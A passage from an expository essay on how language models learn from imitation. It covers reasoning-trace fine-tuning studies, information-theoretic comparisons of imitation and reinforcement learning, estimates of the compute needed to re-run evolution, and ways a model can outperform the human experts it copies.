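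The scheme requires the model to propose a good next step often enough, and whether it does is an empirical question. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured how often models did this on logic puzzles that get harder with every step. In small models the rate fell faster and faster as the puzzles got deeper, while in leading models it held up better, but only partly. A proof that assumes a steady rate therefore gives little evidence about small models on deep problems. The scheme also requires a validator. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) applies the scheme to tasks such as Sudoku, where a program can serve as the validator. The program labels good steps and dead ends, and the model trains on three kinds of action: continue, finish and go back. The experiments check whether the model returns to a position from which it can still succeed,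 because a model can easily learn to write "go back" without learning where to go.

The model learns to backtrack by imitation, so neither paper shows that imitation is useless for search. On this argument, imitation fails when the model copies only successful paths.

### Structure and content

A model trained on long reasoning traces could be learning facts, correct calculations, a way of organising an attempt, or just a habit of writing "wait". Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Each model's score is its average over four sets of mathematics problems.

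| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3% |
| As many traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled / 100% | 57.2% / 56.1% |
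| 67% of steps deleted / 100% | 53.5% / 49.5% |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other problems / 100% | 52.0% / 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Models trained on disordered traces evidently copied the style of reflection easily, but without the benefit. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on swapped steps wrote a "Case 2" without a Case 1. A model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used reasoning phrases 45 times as often as the original and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower.

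The second half of the conclusion is too strong. Randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability altogether, which no amount of shuffling did. The training objective suggests why randomising only some of the digits did so little harm. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left alone, plus 7% by luck) and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will still calculate correctly, so tolerating some random digits is different from ignoring content. When all the digits are random, each has a 10% chance, and the model can only learn to write digits at random.

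Small changes to structure also did little harm. Altering a third of the steps left scores between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as randomising half or more of the digits. Structural damage was clearly worse than wrong digits only when most of the steps were out of place. Shuffling also damages content, in a sense, because a step that refers to "the equation above" becomes false when a different equation is above it. The safest interpretation is that the student model could already do arithmetic and learned from the traces how one step should depend on another.

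### A thousand examples

Two groups found in early 2025 that a small number of traces can be enough if the student already knows the mathematics. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong models often failed. They collected solutions from people and models and chose those with clear organisation and frequent checking. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. The model also improved on graduate-level science questions, from 48.0% to 66.7%, and on Chinese examination problems, although the training set contained no Chinese problems.

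In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised accuracy on the same contest from 26.7% to 50.0%. The two groups started from the same model but report starting scores ten points apart. The contest has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems, and small differences between such results mean little.

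Training on more examples of the wrong kind made the model worse. Ye and colleagues also trained it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Li and colleagues found a similar drop after training on 4,600 short solutions, with the score on 500 easier problems falling from 84.8% to 70.4%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also made their model think for longer by suppressing the marker that ends the thinking and adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish. This raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems, before the gains levelled off and the model began to repeat itself. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer thinking appears to help such models largely because the comparison includes runs where a length limit cuts the model off early and lowers its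 score. Models that learned to think longer during reinforcement learning, by contrast, go on to exceed their earlier best. A model can thus copy the length of a long trace but gain less from the extra thinking than the model that wrote it.

### Drawing out or teaching

Both groups attribute their results to abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that if a base model has the necessary knowledge and enough room to write, a few good demonstrations will draw out complex reasoning, however complex the task.

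Ye and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design, but its pretraining included less mathematical text of good quality. It reached 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. Most of the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

Li and colleagues found two further signs that copying traces mostly helps models do more reliably what they could already do occasionally. First, fine-tuning worked about as well when they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to less than 5% of the model, a method that usually does poorly at teaching new facts. Second, they drew up to 128 attempts per problem from models that had not seen the traces and let a perfect verifier choose the best. One attempt by a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts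 by the same model before fine-tuning. Models that rarely succeeded even in several attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from the traces.

Some results count against the idea that imitation only activates abilities a model already has. The makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples by imitation alone, and it scored 72.6% on the same AIME, well above either small-data model. If a thousand examples were enough to activate everything, the other 799,000 should add nothing. The comparison is confounded, because R1 was a better teacher than Gemini (79.8% against 60.0%), and Muennighoff and colleagues got only 53.3% when they used all 59,000 of their own traces. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's 800,000. The gains from DAIL, the training on expanded expert solutions, also count against pure activation.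 They appeared when the model had 128 attempts, so the training did more than make its usual successes more frequent.

The clearest counterexample is the older work on number puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues trained their model from scratch, so it had no earlier ability for the search records to draw out, and all its skill at search and arithmetic came from copying them. The theory of Joshi and colleagues likewise assumes a learner that starts with no information about the rule except the family it belongs to.

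These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the number of records. Half a million can teach an untrained model a procedure, while a thousand can do little more than teach a pretrained model which of its procedures to use and in what order. "Activation" explains less than it seems to, because the base model got its abilities from pretraining, which is also imitation. The small-data results show that most of the learning happened earlier, but they don't show that it happened without copying.

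### How closely the copy resembles human thinking

A model that reasons well after copying traces does not necessarily reason as people do. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compared about 192,000 traces from 18 models with its transcripts of people thinking aloud. The researchers checked every trace for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, checking a result, working backward from the goal and judging one's own knowledge.

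The models used nearly all of them, but differed from humans in when they used them and in how they monitored their own progress. Models most often began building a solution before they had set out what the problem involved. Successful attempts by both models and humans tended to begin by identifying the relevant features and constraints. Models also monitored themselves less on ill-defined problems, while humans tended to do so more.

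People and models differed most when they failed. People's speech became incoherent and they talked more about their own uncertainty, while models' traces stayed highly coherent. The elements present in a trace also predicted correct answers better for people than for models, so a reader can tell less from a model's trace about whether to trust it.

Training on finished writing might produce this pattern, since authors remove their confusion before they publish. The study can't establish that cause, because it compared fully trained models, whose developers may also have used reinforcement learning, and because it compared written traces with brief, incomplete speech.

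Another experiment helps show whether the models lacked the missing habits or just didn't use them. The researchers instructed models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the values in conflict, listing possible resolutions, and then working out the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on ill-structured problems overall, while weaker models got worse. The strongest models, at least, could already carry out these steps but had not been using them at the right time.

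## What copying costs compared with trial and error and with evolution

A learner that copies a worked solution doesn't have to find it. Copying saves more work when the learner was less likely to find the solution alone, and information theory gives a way to measure how much.

### Bits per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so a surprising event carries more than an expected one. The pretraining penalty is the same quantity, calculated with a logarithm of a different base. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the average penalty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a pretrained model can compress the information in text.

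Suppose a problem requires ten either-or decisions and a model guesses each one. It gets all ten right once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts. If a verifier reports only "right" or "wrong", each attempt gives the model on average at most

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p) bits,

where p is the success rate. For p = 1/1,024 the two terms are about 0.0098 and 0.0014, which makes 0.011 bits. The total is tiny because the verdict is nearly always "wrong", as the model could have predicted. On average the model needs 1,024 attempts to reach its first success, and it needs about 3,070 to have a 95% chance of at least one.

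| Success rate | Expected attempts to first success | Most bits per verdict | Bits from seeing the one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 19.9 |

Verdicts also carry little information when the model almost always succeeds. At a 99% success rate, a verdict carries 0.081 bits, the same as at 1%.

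A demonstration, by contrast, can give the model up to 1,000 bits if it is a trace of 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of one bit per token. At 0.011 bits per attempt, the model would need about 90,000 attempts to get as much information from verdicts. If each attempt is as long as the trace, it would have to write about 90 million tokens. Writing also takes longer per token than reading, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

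*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the comparison on a very simple task, memorising one number between 1 and N. Its 60 training runs supported the prediction that a learner shown the number needs roughly one episode however large N is, while a learner told only whether each guess is right needs more tries as N grows.

A learner gets some information even from a wrong guess. If it gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average. Guessing in those proportions and being told only whether the guess is right provides 0.91. With two equally likely answers, the difference disappears because ruling out one reveals the other. But a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and ruling out one usually provides almost no information about which is right.

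### Counts for real models

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applied this kind of count to leading systems in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11, and once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict so much from context that each token provides perhaps 3 bits. As a check, Ord divided the storage in GPT-4's weights (about 3×10^13 bits, on an estimate of 10^12 weights) by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

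Ord based his estimate for RL on the length of an attempt. In 2025, reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per contest problem, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token from a single verdict. On software tasks that take a person an hour or more, an attempt might take a million tokens. Ord concluded that moving to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

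*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the verdict conveys so little information in policy gradient methods, the usual form of RL. After each attempt, the training program computes the change to the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and multiplies it by a number that depends on the reward. The program can compute the change without knowing the reward, so everything the model learns about what earns reward comes through that number. If the number can take B different values, it carries at most log2 B bits. If the model never succeeds, the number never varies and so carries no information.

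By this count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, received at most about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per token, 5,300 traces of 1,000 tokens each would contain the same number of bits.

Thinking Machines Lab also trained Llama-3.1-8B by RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits in total. Training only 3 million added weights, with the model's original 8 billion fixed, worked as well as training all the weights. In imitation learning on large data sets, small sets of added weights ran out of capacity and did worse than full training. The RL result fits the theory but doesn't test it closely. A network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the added weights could hold about 6 million bits, and the result would probably have been the same if each attempt had supplied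 ten bits instead of one.

Some forms of trial and error can also exceed the one-bit limit. A verifier can give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a learner that tries to predict how its surroundings respond to each action can learn from everything it observes along the way.

### Why raw bits mislead

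In the ten-decision problem, only ten bits of the trace record the decisions that matter. The other 990 come from wording, notation and the order in which the writer put things. The copier learns these too, because nothing marks the tokens that made the difference. In trial and error, all the information in a verdict is about success. Finding a solution takes 1,024 attempts on average, and their verdicts together carry about 11 bits, close to the ten that matter in the trace. Copying is therefore more efficient by a factor of about 1,000, the number of attempts it skips. The raw count gave a factor of 90,000 mostly because it included the bits that describe style.

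Ord gives a similar warning about his own figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some of that information, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, has little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain how RL can be so effective. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten, which seems at odds with the idea that it conveys almost no information. According to the essay, pretraining supplies a great deal of information, but about the wrong goal. Predicting a particular token in the middle of a solution rarely affects whether the solution works, so most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to the task.

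The essay's second piece of evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning corrects the model at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the only outside information in the model's own text is the verifier's decision to keep it, so fine-tuning on that text doesn't provide a thousand bits. RL also learns from the failed attempts, which this kind of fine-tuning discards.

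The speed of RL also depends on where it starts. The essay, which is presented as speculative, accepts Patel's argument that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a reasonable level. A few well-targeted bits of information can then change behaviour a lot, but they can't teach a language from nothing. Earlier game-playing systems that learned by RL from scratch had to get every bit from rewards. They needed enormous amounts of play to master simple Atari games that a person, who already knows how to see and act, picks up in minutes.

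Ord suspects that the shortage of bits will limit the breadth of what RL teaches. RL can take a model very far on the tasks its developers choose, whereas pretraining on everything people write about also improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. He has argued separately that using roughly 10,000 times more computing for RL gives the same benefit as using 100 times more when the model is in use. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on how RL scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

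The advantage of copying over guessing grows with the difficulty of the problem, however many bits of one kind are worth one bit of the other. Each further either-or decision doubles the expected number of attempts but adds only one bit to the description of the answer. With 30 decisions, a guesser needs about a billion attempts, and a copier needs 30 relevant bits. Trial and error avoids this doubling when there is feedback on partial progress, as when a model can recognise each wrong step immediately.

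### The price of re-running evolution

Natural selection had feedback of this kind, since an animal with a slightly better nervous system could have slightly more offspring. It is also the only search known to have produced human thinking without thinkers to copy. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat that search on computers.

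One estimate of the computing needed to simulate evolution is based on the number of neurons, on the grounds that testing a candidate brain means simulating what it does. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals makes 10^25. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model. More abstract models might need a thousand times fewer, and the most detailed ones need about 10^10. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

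Shulman and Bostrom estimated the requirement at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although the inputs they list give a low end of about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. They judged that another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate could be far higher than what an engineer would need. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but had no good way to choose among those numbers. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the bodies and surroundings that the simulated animals would need. Simulating a physically exact world would make the project infeasible,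 though they doubted that evolving intelligence required one.

A further problem with using evolution to measure difficulty is that anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens. If intelligence arises on a fraction p of the planets with life, the expected amount of evolution needed to produce it is one planet's history divided by p. We can learn little about p from our one success, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which p is 1 in 10^1000. They find that the evidence, such as abilities that evolved more than once, rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could be that hard to evolve, but not all.

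In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used similar calculations to forecast when AI would transform the world. According to Epoch AI, her "evolution anchor" assumes that training such an AI takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, which she estimated at about 10^41 operations. Her "lifetime anchor" uses the computation that one human brain performs as a person grows up. That is about 10^24 operations, from 10^15 per second over about 10^9 seconds (30 years), though her median estimate for training a machine on this assumption was about 10^28. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing how much AI would gain from scale, but finds her central forecast of the 2050s no longer plausible.

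According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that the largest models may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

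| | Operations in total |
|---|---|
| Re-running evolution, from the inputs of Shulman and Bostrom | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 |
| Evolution since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| One human brain over 30 years | 10^24 |
| Cotra's median for a machine, lifetime anchor | 10^28 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |

These models therefore used at most about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of computation, which is about a million billion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution.

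### Results without the search that found them

The obvious explanation for that gap is that the model learns from human text. Evolution produced brains that can reason, and people then spent thousands of years working out how to write numbers, solve equations and prove theorems. A model that trains on a textbook gets the results without going through the failed species or the abandoned methods. The arithmetic of the ten decisions applies here on a huge scale, since a result that took a very long search may take only a few pages to describe. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, a store of past work that made early progress possible and that something else may later replace.

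The ratio shouldn't be taken as the amount of computation saved by learning from text, because most of the neural activity in Cotra's total went into moving, feeding and escaping, and no one knows how much of it a well-designed search for intelligence would have to repeat. If Shulman and Bostrom's largest estimate of the saving, 25 orders of magnitude, were right, 10^41 operations would shrink to 10^16, which a laptop could perform in about a day. Nobody has evolved a reasoning system with so little computation, so the true figure is presumably much higher, but the range of possible figures is still very wide.

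Critics object that text records results but not the process that produced them. Evolution's most valuable product was a brain that keeps learning, and people mostly write down what such brains concluded. A copied solution to the ten-decision problem settles only those ten decisions. On a new problem with ten unrelated decisions, the copier is back to one success in 1,024 attempts. The computing figures give this objection some support, since a person learns to reason with one lifetime of computation and the models may have used up to a hundred. The comparison isn't fair, however, because a person inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped, and no person learns law, organic chemistry and forty programming languages.

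Most problems are more closely related than the objection implies. People also write down methods, and a small model that Gandhi and colleagues trained from scratch on search records could search for answers to number puzzles it had never seen. It is harder to say whether a model could also copy the way people learn. But a model doesn't have to copy the whole process for a search to become practical. If pretraining raises the success rate on an unsolved problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the expected number of attempts falls from a million to a hundred, even though no one ever wrote the answer down. If nothing in the text is relevant to the problem, the success rate doesn't change, and the search still takes an expected million attempts.

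## How a copy can outdo the people it copies

A model trained only on records of human play or writing, with no verifier and no trial and error, can still outperform everyone who supplied them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave this effect its name, which occurs when a model's average score is higher than that of the best expert it imitates.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose a chess position has seven legal moves, and only one is right. Each player in the game records chooses the right move 40% of the time and each of the six wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these players learns the same percentages. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it matches the players' 40%, but if it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time.

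Most language models can be set between these extremes by adjusting the temperature (τ). The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. The last column below shows what happens if the players share a mistake, choosing the right move 40% of the time, one tempting wrong move 50% of the time and another wrong move 10% of the time.

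| Temperature | Right, if wrong moves are scattered | Right, if players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model in this setting can't outperform its best source at a temperature of τ = 1. Copying gives it the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most probable move, which works something like a vote. This can help even when there is only one expert, if that person's errors are random, or when most of the experts don't know the right move. If one player in ten knows the right move and the other nine pick at random among seven possible moves, the right move gets about 23% of the choices and each wrong move about 13%.

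More voters don't cure a shared mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If one question in ten is like that, even an unlimited number of voters will get one in ten wrong. Milder correlation also reduces the value of numbers. For n voters with a correlation of γ between them, the vote is only as sharp as one among

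n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters,

which can never exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, a million voters are worth no more than ten independent ones.

Language models' errors can be strongly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote also weighted weak and strong models equally, so correlation may not explain the whole shortfall.

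### Chess players below a rating cap

To test their theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small chess models, called ChessFormers, on human games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games were strings of text, and the models learned to predict the next character without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

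At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95 points in 100 games, so the model with a cap of 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. It exceeded its cap only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

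The gain came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually choose sensibly but lose games by blundering, and different players blunder in different ways. The model also picked the move Stockfish rated best more often, though still less than 30% of the time.

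Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players below 1500 varied their moves less than players below 1000. A 1000-rated player may also resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three data sets and from positions that occurred over 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. A simpler explanation that also fits is that 1500 may have been about as well as a network of that size could play without seeing the board, since two models with different caps stopped near 1500 and the third did not exceed it.

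A newer model shows that the choice of whom to copy still matters. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network four times as large on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It always plays its highest-scoring legal move, and it reached a rating of 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890, though some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone. Stockfish's scale differs from the players' Lichess ratings, so these figures don't show whether the model outplayed the people it copied. Badanin also cites a similar network, rated 2895, that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which come from search.

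Zhang and colleagues say that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Averaging can still produce a text that nobody wrote. If people get each step of a five-step argument right 40% of the time, about one attempt in a hundred is right throughout (0.4^5 ≈ 1%). A model that takes the most common choice at each step gets the whole argument right every time, as long as the errors are scattered enough that no wrong choice is as common as the right one. The complete argument may be new to humanity, but it isn't a new insight, because each step was already the most common choice and combining the steps is routine.

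### Finding the person who knows

The proof that a model can't transcend its sources at τ = 1 assumes that each expert is equally likely to have written any given record. People in fact write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 55%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer 90% of the text on codes, a model that copies both will be right

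0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

of the time in either field, without any change of temperature. If both wrote equally about everything, it would score 55%, and if each wrote mainly about the other's field, 27%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts a and b, they proved that a model can beat both only if

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) > 0,

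where the average runs over the test questions. Each expert must, on the whole, have written more on the questions where that expert does better. In the example every question contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The researchers tested selection and averaging on a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on those paragraphs. In the averaging test, each expert had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at τ = 1. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts,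 the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Selection fails when the people who write most about a subject know least about it, because the training penalty does not depend on whether the writer is right. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that a language model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

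Developers can add some of the missing information. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes a model on human labels and a record of who supplied each one. It treats every label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and estimates from the labels alone how far to trust each person. Because it assumes errors are random, it would presumably overrate people who share a popular misconception. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives a chess model a separate expert network for each of several grandmasters and a component that learns which expert to use. This model played better than one that blended all the experts' weights into one. It also beat versions with the same design and training budget whose experts had learned from randomly shuffled games, so differences between the players must have contributed to the gain.

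Cunningham distinguishes several standards for calling a machine superhuman. A machine meets his "strong" standard if its average error is smaller than that of the best single person. The "super-strong" standard is much harder to meet, because the machine must do better than whoever answers each question best. Selection can easily meet the strong standard, since nobody is an expert in every field, but it can't meet the super-strong one, because every correct answer came from someone who already had it.

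### Combining what different people know

A model can also answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose one expert writes that Ada Venn was born in Orlo but doesn't know who the mayor is, and another writes that the mayor of Orlo is Tam Reed but has never heard of Venn. A model that has learned both facts could name the mayor of Venn's birthplace, though neither expert could.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it on single facts from many experts and on up to 80,000 examples that each joined two facts known by the same expert, then had it join facts from different experts. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but joined them correctly only 34% of the time. A shortcut based on which names often occur together would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples in training, and varying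 the wording of the single facts raised it to 37%.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step had a much larger effect, raising accuracy above 60%. Once the model has written "Orlo", it only needs to recall who is mayor there, a fact one of the experts has already provided. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns a combination problem back into a selection problem.

An answer of this kind can be new to humanity, and it meets Cunningham's super-strong standard. It resembles what Boden calls combinational creativity, but in a limited form, because the question specifies which two relations to follow, and following them is routine. In real research, the hard part is often noticing that two facts belong together, which this experiment didn't test.

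Cunningham suggests two further ways an imitator could outdo the people it copies. First, people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. A model that has learned to predict their judgements contains this tacit knowledge, but using it to find better answers requires search. Second, a model may have different expectations from people about which patterns are likely, so one that learned to predict astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.

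*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows on a tiny scale that a network can recover a rule missing from its examples. The researchers withheld every direct example of a logical pattern called XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They proved that methods that guess by similarity to known cases would score 0% on it. A two-layer network, built from the same kinds of parts as a language model, found the rule in 47 of 60 training runs. This refutes the claim that such networks can only fill in gaps between their examples. But the researchers chose the rule and designed the task that made it recoverable, so we can't infer much from the result about how often a large model will find an unknown rule in ordinary text.

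### Predicting more than the writer knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes a more general argument that training on human text doesn't prevent a model from becoming smarter than the people who wrote the text. He starts from the training objective, which rewards any improvement in predicting the next token, whatever process produced that token.

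He then argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write down "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Scientists can run an experiment and report what happened, but a model has to work out the result in advance. An earlier post with a similar argument, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, gives the example of games between chess programs. A person can paste the moves into a web page without understanding them, but a model needs to play like the programs to predict the moves well.

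Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict which mistake a writer will make, a model needs a lot of information about both the subject and the writer. He compares such a model to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. People may also spend hours on a passage, while the model must predict it with a fixed amount of computation per token, so matching them may require faster thinking than theirs.

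He concludes that a model as able as the best human writer would still make prediction errors, and that training would keep rewarding it for removing them. The training objective therefore has no ceiling at human level. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against treating the smartest human author as a limit.

This conclusion is sound, and the main critic in the discussion below the post accepts it. But the critic objects to Yudkowsky's statement that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", because human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. The critic adds that failing at a task doesn't show that one mind is inferior to another, since a phone can store a random number of 50,000 digits and a person can't. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only to rebut the claim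 that an imitator can't surpass its sources.

Training may get nowhere near the optimum, even though the objective has no ceiling. As the critic points out, people would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, and they still can't do it. Brains and models both have limited resources, and predicting a writer's random slips would usually waste those resources. Suppose one token in ten million is a digit of a prime factor, and the model guesses these digits at random, for a penalty of about 2.3 each. Learning to factor perfectly would then lower its average penalty by only 0.00000023, so there would be little pressure to learn it. The texts also give the factors without the steps for finding them, and Joshi and colleagues proved that leaving out the steps can make a long procedure infeasible to learn.

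A second difficulty would remain even for a perfect predictor, because it would write what people would have written, including their mistakes. It would reproduce the mixture of experts exactly, and Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model can't beat the best expert at τ = 1 if all the experts are equally likely to have written each record. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined prompting a model with the announcement of a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The model might continue with a valid proof, but if most texts that open this way contain a bad proof, a perfect predictor would usually write a bad one, even if it could write a valid one.

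This limit applies to text that expresses what people think, and much less to text that records what they observed. Cunningham illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks where Venus will be on 16 June, and the other begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If astronomers held a mistaken theory, a perfect predictor would answer the question with the wrong position their theory gives, but would complete the observation with the planet's actual position. A researcher could then collect many of these predicted observations and look for the pattern behind them.

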